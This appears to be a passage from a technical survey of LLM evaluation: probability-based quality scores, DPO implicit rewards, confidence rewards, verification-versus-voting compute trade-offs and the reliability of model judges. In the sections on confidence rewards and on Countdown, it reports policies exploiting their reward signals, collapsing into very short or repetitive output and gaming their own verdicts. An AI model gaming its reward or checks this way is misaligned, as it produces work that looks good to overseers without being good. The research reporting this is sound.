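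Meister and colleagues collected human ratings of stories and summaries, some written by people and some generated by models with different methods of choosing tokens. The best-rated stories clustered around the model's average log-probability, and the worst-rated ones were mostly more probable than that. The pattern also held when log-probability was averaged per token, so length doesn't explain it. Texts within one standard deviation of the average were rated significantly higher than texts outside that range. But the range is wide, and the finding doesn't help to choose between two responses within it.

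More recent ratings show the same pattern. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), people rated 300 texts from 1 to 5. Texts from beam search, which searches for high-probability sequences, received the lowest average rating, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human writing.

Good text can also score badly because of a few words. A token with a probability of 0.001 lowers the total log probability by 6.9, about as much as 65 tokens with a probability of 0.9. An unusual surname or surprising fact may lower the total this much, even when it is correct and is what the reader most needs to know. A vague response that leaves it out will score higher.

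### Comparing two probabilities

Much of what makes a text probable is unrelated to how well it answers the request. A researcher can remove part of this unrelated effect by comparing the text's probability under two different conditions. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a survey, describes a method called FFLM that does this to check whether a summary is faithful to its article. A faithful summary should become more probable when the model can see relevant information from the article. A rare name in the summary lowers both probabilities, so comparing them cancels much of its effect.

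DPO leads to a similar comparison between two models. Training on human preferences usually rewards the policy for responses that people prefer and penalizes it for drifting from a reference model, normally the same model before this training. The ideal policy for this objective has a known form:

policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

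r(x, y) = β × log( policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, credit this result to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023. The last term is the same for every response to a request, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts the remaining log-ratio into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training, anyone with both the policy and the reference model can use the log-ratio to score new responses.

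Suppose β is 0.1 and the two models assign these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, in familiar wording | −20 | −19 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Response B, in unusual wording | −40 | −35 | 5 | 0.5 |

Both models assign A a much higher probability than B. But preference training increased B's probability by a much larger factor than A's, so B gets the higher score, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 60 per cent chance of being preferred. Length and rare words lower a response's probability under both models, so dividing by the reference model's probability cancels most of their effect and leaves the effect of preference training.

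But the formula holds exactly only for an ideal policy. A real one may have learned habits along with the preferences, such as using bulleted lists, and the log-ratio then rewards those habits too. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the log-ratio with scalar reward models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*. The log-ratio fitted the training pairs about as well, but on pairs from other sources it was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. Zhang and colleagues also found that verifiers trained with DPO were worse at ranking solutions than GenRM. The log-ratio is therefore a usable score that needs no training beyond DPO, but a model trained to judge is usually better.

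Tan and colleagues used the same formula to show that plain probability can point the wrong way. Taking logarithms of the ideal policy gives

log policy(y | x) = log reference(y | x) + r(x, y) / β − log Z(x)

In a large sample of the policy's own responses, the average of the left side is close to a constant. The two averages on the right must then trade off, so a sample with a higher average reward than another has a lower average probability under the reference model. Tan and colleagues found this trade-off in real models trained on human feedback. But it applies to averages over many texts, and they also observed Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups can reverse within each group. The result therefore doesn't imply that the less probable of two responses is better.

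### The probability of a known answer

A probability is easier to interpret when the text is known to be correct. Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, build a training reward this way. The policy writes its reasoning for a problem. The program then discards the policy's own answer, puts the known answer in its place, and computes the answer's probability given the reasoning:

reward = p(correct answer | problem, reasoning)

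In the earlier problem about Jeff and Brad, the model might assign "80 dollars" a probability of 0.95 after reasoning that concludes that Brad gets 20 dollars, but 0.02 after reasoning that starts by giving Brad 100 dollars. This method doesn't need a judge to compare answers, which is useful in subjects where the same answer can take many forms.

When a problem's answer has only one correct wording, this reward equals the average of an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, because it is the probability that the policy would answer correctly after its reasoning. VeriFree uses this probability instead of sampling one answer and scoring it, so the reward is less noisy. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), which introduces VeriFree, reports that the method matched or beat training with a model verifier on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics.

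When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities can again be either multiplied or averaged. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, because the policy would have used a synonym for the last word. The product is 0.008 and the average is 0.60. VeriFree uses the product. RLPR uses the average, which lowers the score less for a difference in wording but may also leave it high when the policy would have got a digit wrong. RLPR then subtracts the probability of the answer without any reasoning, so a policy gets little reward for an answer it could have guessed from the question. *RLPR* (2025) reports that its method scored 7.6 points higher than VeriFree on TheoremQA and 7.5 points higher on Minerva, two sets of technical questions. Across seven benchmarks, the method averaged 1.6 points more than one with a trained verifier. RLPR's developers made these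 comparisons themselves.

The same idea works on ordinary text, where the next words serve as the known answer. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) describe RLP, a method in which a model reasons before it predicts the next token and earns a larger reward the more its reasoning improves the prediction. They count such rewards as external because the text exists independently of the model.

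All these rewards check only whether the reasoning leads towards the answer, so they share the weakness of labels based on final answers.

### Confidence as a reward

Also in 2025, several groups trained models on their own confidence, with no correct answers at all. Intuitor rewards a quantity called self-certainty:

self-certainty = (1/T) × Σ KL( U ‖ p(· | x, earlier tokens) )

U is a distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's prediction is from U. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the divergence is 0 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.25, 0.43 if it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Self-certainty therefore depends on the model's whole prediction at each step, unlike the probability of a response, which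 depends only on the tokens the model wrote.

Entropy minimization similarly rewards low uncertainty, and one version uses the response's mean log-probability as the reward. TTRL applies self-consistency to training by rewarding a solution when its answer matches the most common one.

He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, rewarding the model's most common answer worked as well as rewarding the known correct answer, and sometimes better. Later, the model rewarded for its most common answer became more consistent in its answers but less accurate.

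The decline took a different form with each reward:

| Reward | Effect of continued training |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Mean log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Agreement with the most common answer | Slow decline |

The top two rows are the total and the mean from the start of this section, apart from the logarithm. The policy exploited the weaknesses expected from the arithmetic. Changes to the training settings postponed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for all such rewards. Their results for self-certainty fit this conclusion less well, because training with it stayed stable throughout some experiments, though with little improvement.

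Their explanation is that these rewards only strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's solutions reach its most common answer, and each round of training doubles the odds of that answer. Its share then rises to 57, 73, 84 and 91 per cent, whether the answer is right or wrong. They tested this by training the model separately on each of 25 problems, with mean log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the model's most probable answer was right on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

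Sharpening alone can't account for all the gains, however. A Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters was trained with TTRL on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, without seeing the answers. Afterwards a single solution was right 68.1 per cent of the time on average, while a vote over 1,024 solutions from the original model was right on 50.8 per cent of the problems. If training had only made the model certain of its original majority answers, it could not have exceeded 50.8 per cent. Some of those majorities must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because training on one problem affected others. The difference amounts to about five of the 30 problems.

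A model can even improve by training on its own errors. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong and rewarded it for agreeing with that answer. Its scores on two other problem sets still rose. The reward contained almost no correct information about the training problems, so the improvement must have come largely from abilities the model already had. The researchers cite a suggestion that early gains come from learning the expected output format.

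Much of the outcome therefore depends on the starting model. With agreement as the reward, a base Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed within 40 steps, and a base Qwen model with 1.5 billion collapsed within about 200. For a related Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, the rewards stayed more than 80 per cent accurate throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers, so He and colleagues propose using a short run of this kind, which takes little compute, to choose which model to train. A gain from confidence rewards on one Qwen model is weak evidence that the method will work on other models.

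Stability also depends on the amount of data. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. This makes confidence rewards safer for adapting a model to a small set of problems than for general training.

### When the proxy holds

Probability is a reasonable guide to quality when few responses are acceptable and the model already tends to answer correctly. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) studied models that produce the inflected form of a word, such as the past tense of a verb, and found that the empty output was almost never the most probable one. A verb usually has one correct past tense, so a good model can put nearly all its probability on it, whereas a sentence has many good translations that each get only a small share.

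Probability is also a better sign of quality when it depends strongly on something outside the response, such as a source article or a known answer, or when the researcher subtracts a baseline. If neither is true, the score for open-ended writing or for problems beyond the model's ability mostly measures how familiar the text is, which also favors the model's own phrasing.

Asking a model whether its answer is correct can work better than measuring its confidence when checking an answer is easier than finding one. He et al. compared the two methods on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. One model received a reward when it judged its own solution correct, and another received the mean log-probability of its solution as its reward. The model trained on its own verdicts became clearly more accurate on new puzzles. Its verdicts became less accurate around step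 200, when the model began to exploit them, but then recovered. A base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

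## When is checking answers worth its cost?

Every check uses computation that could have generated another solution. Earlier comparisons of generative verifiers with self-consistency (majority voting), including GenRM's, used the same number of solutions for both methods and didn't count the computation used for checking. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) instead gave both methods the same total computation. Self-consistency did better when that total was small, and verification overtook it only when the total was large.

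### The cost of a check

A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it writes. Suppose it writes S solutions to a problem and V verifications of each solution, and a verification is λ times as long as a solution. If writing one solution counts as one unit, the total cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned their verifiers on rationales from GPT-4o, which tended to be longer than the solutions, so they allowed twice as many tokens for a verification as for a solution (λ = 2). With 32 verifications per solution, writing and checking a solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times the compute of writing it alone. Writing and checking four solutions therefore takes as much compute as writing 260 solutions for a vote. The formula leaves out the tokens the verifier reads, and it assumes the same model writes and checks the solutions. A smaller verifier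 would reduce the compute needed for checking in proportion to its size.

When Llama-3.1-8B both wrote and checked the solutions, the verifier matched self-consistency on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. But it needed eight times as much computation once checking was included. Self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The verifier eventually beat self-consistency's best result by 3.8 per cent, using 128 times the computation. The table shows this result and five others. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

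| Solver and verifier | Test | Computation to match voting's best | Computation for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
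| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | Not given | 256× | 2.5% |

The gains are uncertain because the tests used only 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA. A gain of 2.5 per cent on GPQA amounts to fewer than two questions. There is stronger evidence that voting works better on small compute budgets, since it did so in all six settings, including the one with a reasoning model.

Hard problems benefited most from verification. On the hardest level of MATH, the 8-billion-parameter verifier improved on voting by up to 30 per cent in relative terms, which would raise a success rate of 40 per cent to 52 per cent. The fine-tuned Llama verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that the same model needed with only a prompt, so better verifiers should make checking worthwhile at smaller compute budgets.

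### Dividing the budget

A user with a large budget still has to divide it between solutions and checks. With too few solutions, none may be correct, and with too few checks, the verifier may miss the correct one. Singhi and colleagues generated up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 verifications of each, found the best division for every budget, and fitted a curve to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best numbers grew as

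S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

A budget ten times as large should therefore go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each. For Qwen-2.5-7B the multiples are 5.6 and 2.1, and for Llama-3.3-70B they are 4.9 and 2.7. The researchers recommend increasing solutions 1.5 to 2 times faster than verifications, a range that roughly matches the ratio between the exponents.

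Developers face a similar choice when deciding how often a verifier should check a solution that the model is still writing. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that less frequent checks usually compared better with frequent ones as the compute budget grew, although very infrequent checks reduced accuracy.

### Which model should check

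Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a simple system in which a model keeps writing solutions until a verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the system's accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. They therefore measure the benefit of a verifier as

gain = precision − accuracy of the solver

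Suppose 60 per cent of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the incorrect ones. Its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12) = 82 per cent, a gain of 22 points over the model's original accuracy. If it accepted 80 per cent of the incorrect solutions, its precision would be 63 per cent and the gain only 3 points. A developer can estimate this gain from one round of checking on some labeled problems, before spending compute on repeated attempts.

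Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that verifiers usually helped most when they came from a different model family than the solver. The reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. The researchers suggest that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 per cent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Searching for phrases is a crude way to detect checking, however. Stronger models also more often accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family.

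Singhi and colleagues used the same model as solver and verifier, which Lu and colleagues found to be the least favorable arrangement. A verifier from another model family might need less compute to beat voting, but Lu and colleagues didn't compare methods at equal compute.

### Adding a cheap verifier to the vote

Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. If 40 per cent of a model's solutions share one wrong answer and 30 per cent reach the right one, sampling more solutions makes voting more likely to pick the wrong answer. Best-of-N can pick the rarer, correct answer, but sampling more solutions also raises the chance that at least one wrong solution gets a very high score.

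*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* tests two ways of combining votes and scores. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. The other method, pessimistic verification, averages those scores and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers:

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions and n is the number that gave this answer. In an invented example with ten solutions, the correct answer is 36:

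| Answer | Solutions | Score of each | Weighted vote | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| 36 | 3 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.41 |
| 17 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

Self-consistency picks 42 and best-of-N picks 17, while both combined methods pick 36.

The paper's verifier is a scalar model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters wrote the solutions. These are the accuracies with 32 solutions per problem:

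| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Self-consistency | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Average minus penalty | 69.1 | 65.6 |

The combined methods beat voting by only about 2 points, less than one problem on AIME, but they add almost no computing time. Generating 32 solutions took 24 minutes on one processor, and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. Heimdall, a trained generative verifier, took 57 minutes to check each solution twice.

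For budgets below 22.5 minutes, the combined methods were more accurate than Heimdall. Their largest lead, 15.3 points, came at 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, this is enough to write 16 solutions and score them with the scalar model, but only about enough to write one and check it twice with Heimdall. With two more minutes, Heimdall had time for four solutions, and the lead shrank to 2.8 points. Heimdall did better on large budgets, where extra solutions add little.

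### Combining weak verifiers

Another approach is to combine many imperfect verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 open reward models and prompted judges in a system called Weaver. A simple average of scores can let poor verifiers outweigh good ones. Averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1 per cent accuracy across four tests, compared with 72.2 per cent from voting.

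Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, and it estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and two verifiers each accept 80 per cent of the correct responses and 20 per cent of the incorrect ones. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34 per cent of all responses. If each instead accepted responses independently at random half the time, both would accept only 25 per cent. Weaver needs labels for only 1 per cent of the problems, which it uses to estimate the share of responses that are correct.

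It then combines the verdicts using Bayes' rule. Suppose a verifier that is right 90 per cent of the time accepts a response and two that are right 60 per cent of the time reject it. A majority vote would reject the response, but the odds that it is correct are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

With 100 responses per problem from Llama-3.3-70B, Weaver was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 for a perfect verifier. The method assumes that verifiers make independent errors. When verifiers make the same errors, they agree more often and can look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard problems. They also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard problems, but they sorted the problems by the observed share of correct responses, which a user without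 labels wouldn't know.

Weaver uses 35.35 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) for the 100 responses to one problem. To reduce this, the researchers trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores, which cut the computation by 97 per cent, to 1.01 exaFLOPs. The paper also reports a reduction of 99.97 per cent, which probably excludes the computation used to write the responses. On GPQA, the small model kept 98.2 per cent of Weaver's performance, but it was trained on four-fifths of the same dataset. Using this method on a new subject may require running the full set of verifiers first to produce training data.

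### Answers that can't be counted

Essays, proofs and most programs rarely match, so voting doesn't work and the remaining choice is how to judge them. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models judge their own programs, either by scoring each one or by comparing them in pairs. With 64 calls, a model can write 32 programs and score each once, or write 16 and make 48 comparisons. With that many calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct arrived at a correct program 45 per cent of the time using comparisons and about 33 per cent using separate scores. The two methods didn't use exactly equal compute, because the model has to read two programs for each comparison.

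Scoring each program separately often failed because too many programs got the maximum score. In one case, 12 of 16 programs scored 10 out of 10, and the selected one was too slow. Comparing programs in pairs helped most on hard problems, where it raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 40.2 per cent for a single attempt to 63.9 per cent. These gains from self-checking are larger than those Lu and colleagues found, perhaps because a model that accepts nearly every answer can still pick the better of two programs.

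Comparing every pair soon takes a lot of computation. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use a shorter tournament to select among records of software agents' work. They first compare each of N records with two others, then compare every record with the k leaders. This takes N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so choosing among 20 records with three leaders takes 74 instead of 190. They also measured how often their judge preferred a successful record to a failed one. Repeating each evaluation 16 times raised this rate from 74.7 to 77.4 per cent, while combining three criteria reached 78.3 per cent. Using different criteria may therefore be a better use of computation than repetition, though the test used only 200 records.

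Programs can also be checked by running them, but this requires tests. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) uses the model's own judgments to choose among programs and improve them, because reliable test generators are hard to write. In preliminary experiments, adding unit tests improved the results further.

With proofs, how you combine repeated checks can matter more than how many you run. Suppose a single check has a 30 per cent chance of finding a subtle error. With nine independent checks, a majority would find it only 10 per cent of the time, but at least one would find it 96 per cent of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) therefore rejects a proof if any check finds an error, and reports that this works while majority voting barely helps. The risk is rejecting sound proofs, because if each check wrongly rejected 1 per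 cent of them, nine checks would reject 9 per cent.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares methods of checking proofs while limiting wrongly rejected proofs to 5 per cent. On one set of Putnam solutions, 16 votes from gpt-oss-120b caught 38.4 per cent of the invalid ones. OSVerify, which uses one component to propose possible errors and a validator to check them, caught 70.4 per cent and beat voting at every matched token budget. Training the validator with reinforcement learning raised the figure to 89.6 per cent. The trained validator matched the untrained one's results with about a quarter of the computation.

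### Reasoning only when needed

A judge can also save computation by reasoning at length only on difficult cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called E-GRM that first produces several short answers in parallel. If at least 80 per cent of them agree, it returns the answer they share. Otherwise it writes several long rationales, and a small scalar model picks the best one. About 58 per cent of the test cases needed only the short answers.

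The compute saved depends on how much longer the rationales are than the short answers. Suppose the judge always writes five short answers, then reasons at length in 42% of cases. If the long reasoning takes as much compute as 20 short answers, the average is 5 + 0.42 × 20 = 13.4, a third less than always reasoning at length. If it takes only as much as eight, the average is about 8.4, slightly more than the 8 needed to reason at length every time.

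Agreement among repeated verdicts is also an imperfect sign that a case is easy. GPT-4o's repeated verdicts on JudgeBench nearly always agreed with each other, even when they were wrong, so a rule that skips long reasoning when verdicts agree would have skipped it on most of GPT-4o's mistakes.

When a response has to meet several requirements, the checks that take the least compute can come first, since failing any one of them is enough to reject it. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how to approve as many good responses as possible on a fixed budget. The number of noisy checks needed to approve a response grows with the inverse square of its margin above the required score, so a response 0.1 above that score needs four times as many checks as one 0.2 above it. The paper's algorithm therefore concentrates on the responses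 that seem to need the fewest checks to approve and leaves the rest undecided when the budget runs out.

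## How often are model judges right?

A model judge may count as right if it prefers the responses that people prefer, or if it picks the objectively correct response. Researchers also check whether a judge gives the same verdict when given the same responses again. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows what the researchers compared the verdicts with.

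### Agreement with people

The best-known early figure comes from MT-bench, for which Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of responses from six chatbots in 2023. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85 per cent of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time. These figures exclude ties and pairs where GPT-4 changed its choice when the responses swapped places. If ties are included and GPT-4's changed choices count as ties, the figures fall to 66 and 63 per cent, compared with a third for random verdicts.

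A model judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without judging better than they do. Suppose each person independently makes the majority's choice 90 per cent of the time. Two people then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of comparisons, but a judge that always makes the majority's choice agrees with each of them on 90 per cent. GPT-4's higher agreement rate therefore suggests that its choices were typical, not that they were better than the human raters'. Easy comparisons also raised the rate, which was about 70 per cent for evenly matched chatbots and nearly 100 per cent when one was much stronger. Developers today mostly need to compare models that are close in quality.

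### Cohen's kappa

Two raters sometimes agree by luck, especially if both use one label most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80 per cent of responses. If each labels half of the responses "correct", they would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 50 per cent by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each labels 80 per cent of them "correct", they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

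Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every response deserves the same label. If two raters each accept 95 of 100 responses but reject different ones, they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. That is a fair result if the aim is to find bad responses, because the raters never agree on one, but it doesn't show how often they agree overall. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) therefore omits kappa and gives raw agreement with two alternative measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1.

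### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran the largest comparison so far in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, using 2,391 comparisons from MT-bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. They set the temperature to zero and, where they could, turned off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it short, so some of these judges may do better in normal use. The table shows seven of them. The first three columns of figures are kappa, and the last two come from MT-bench.

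| Judge | MT-bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.888 | 0.020 |
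| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

On MT-bench, kappa was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9 per cent and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. Gemini's raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement were 50 per cent, and 0.77 if it were one-third, as they assume. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them. If so, about 15 points of Gemini's gap come from chance and the rest from ties. GPT-4's 66 per cent agreement from 2023, which counted ties, also corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5.

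The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. In the paper's table, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a difference of 15 places, although the paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14. Minimax M2.7 moved the other way, from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

One reason is that MT-bench barely separates the judges. The 21 judges' kappa scores span 13.5 points on MT-bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench, so a tiny difference on MT-bench can move a judge several places in the ranking. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-bench, which suggests no progress in two years, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

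The benchmarks also measure different abilities. MT-bench tests whether a judge matches people's preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it picks the correct answer. Rankings can change again on other tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 judges with human raters and finds that Mixtral 8x22B agreed with the raters more than GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.81 against 0.73. But Mixtral did worse than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks that Norman and colleagues used, and came last on JudgeBench. A developer who picks a judge from a single leaderboard may therefore get a poor one for their task.

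### Agreement with itself

Norman and colleagues ran most of the judges three to five times on the same pairs. Repeatability was usually above 0.9, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But two judges with a repeatability above 0.95 also had a position bias above 0.10. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the first response's share of wins when the judge sees every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69 per cent of the time. A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable but have the maximum bias of 0.5.

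Swapping the order of the two responses reveals inconsistency that repeating the same comparison misses. Qwen 3 8B changed its choice after a swap on 19 per cent of MT-bench pairs and 37 per cent of JudgeBench pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 4 per cent and 2 per cent. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge test it in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, report kappa, and use one benchmark of preferences and one of correctness.

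They also looked for verbosity bias, a preference for longer responses. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, close to zero. But they used a single prompt for comparing pairs, and they warn against applying the result to other rubrics.

Stability also varies with the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that differences in how often verdicts changed were explained more by the type of question than by which of two judges, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini, was used. The two judges preferred the same response on 22 of 29 questions, a kappa of 0.51. This suggests that about one result in four could depend on which judge a researcher uses, though with so few questions the estimate is rough.

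### Tests of correctness

The questions in *JudgeBench* cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so a judge can't pick the right one by recognizing the stronger model. In 2024, strong models such as GPT-4o did little better than guessing. In the 2026 tests, excluding ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96.4 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.6 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 66.7 per cent in those tests but 50.9 per cent in the calibration study described earlier, so scores from papers with different prompts and scoring rules can't be reliably compared.

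*RM-Bench* (2024) combines small errors with differences in style, and covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the good and the bad answer each come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting, which makes nine pairings per question. The good answer is more elaborate in three pairings, the bad answer is more elaborate in another three, and the styles match in the rest. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer and guessed when the styles matched would therefore score 50 per cent. Of the nearly 40 reward models tested when the benchmark appeared, even the best struggled to beat chance when the bad answer was the more elaborate one.

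RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Except in the ties cases, the judge must find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that the score is a good guide to a reward model's performance in best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, a high score is necessary for good results but doesn't guarantee them.

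For recent scores on all three, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested 21 judges in a study published in September. They turned every test into a choice between two responses and used samples of the benchmarks, so their figures aren't official scores. These are the results for Kimi K3, a large open model from 2026:

| Test | Basis of the correct choice | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
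| JudgeBench | The answer is objectively correct | 154 | 93.5 |
| RM-Bench | The answer lacks a small but decisive error | 286 | 83.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | The answer is accurate, safe and follows the request | 414 | 94.4 |
| Arena-Expert | A person voted for it | 449 | 59.0 |

The RewardBench 2 figure would be lower in the official format, where the judge picks the best of four responses. If a judge prefers the good response to each of three bad ones 94.4 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it picks the best of the four 84 per cent of the time. On RM-Bench, the judge trained on human reasons scored 87.1 per cent, which is higher than Kimi K3's result, though again on a different sample.

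The last row shows that a judge can nearly always find the correct answer yet predict people's preferences only a little better than chance. Part of that gap may be unavoidable because people disagree. If they would split 70 to 30 over a pair of responses, no judge can match a single person's vote more than 70 per cent of the time on average.

### Feedback on student programs

Benchmarks usually contain about as many bad responses as good ones, or more, but in practice errors may be rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, given the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results. Human experts labeled every piece of feedback from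 six of the models and found about 7.5 per cent invalid, because it suggested something wrong or described code that wasn't there.

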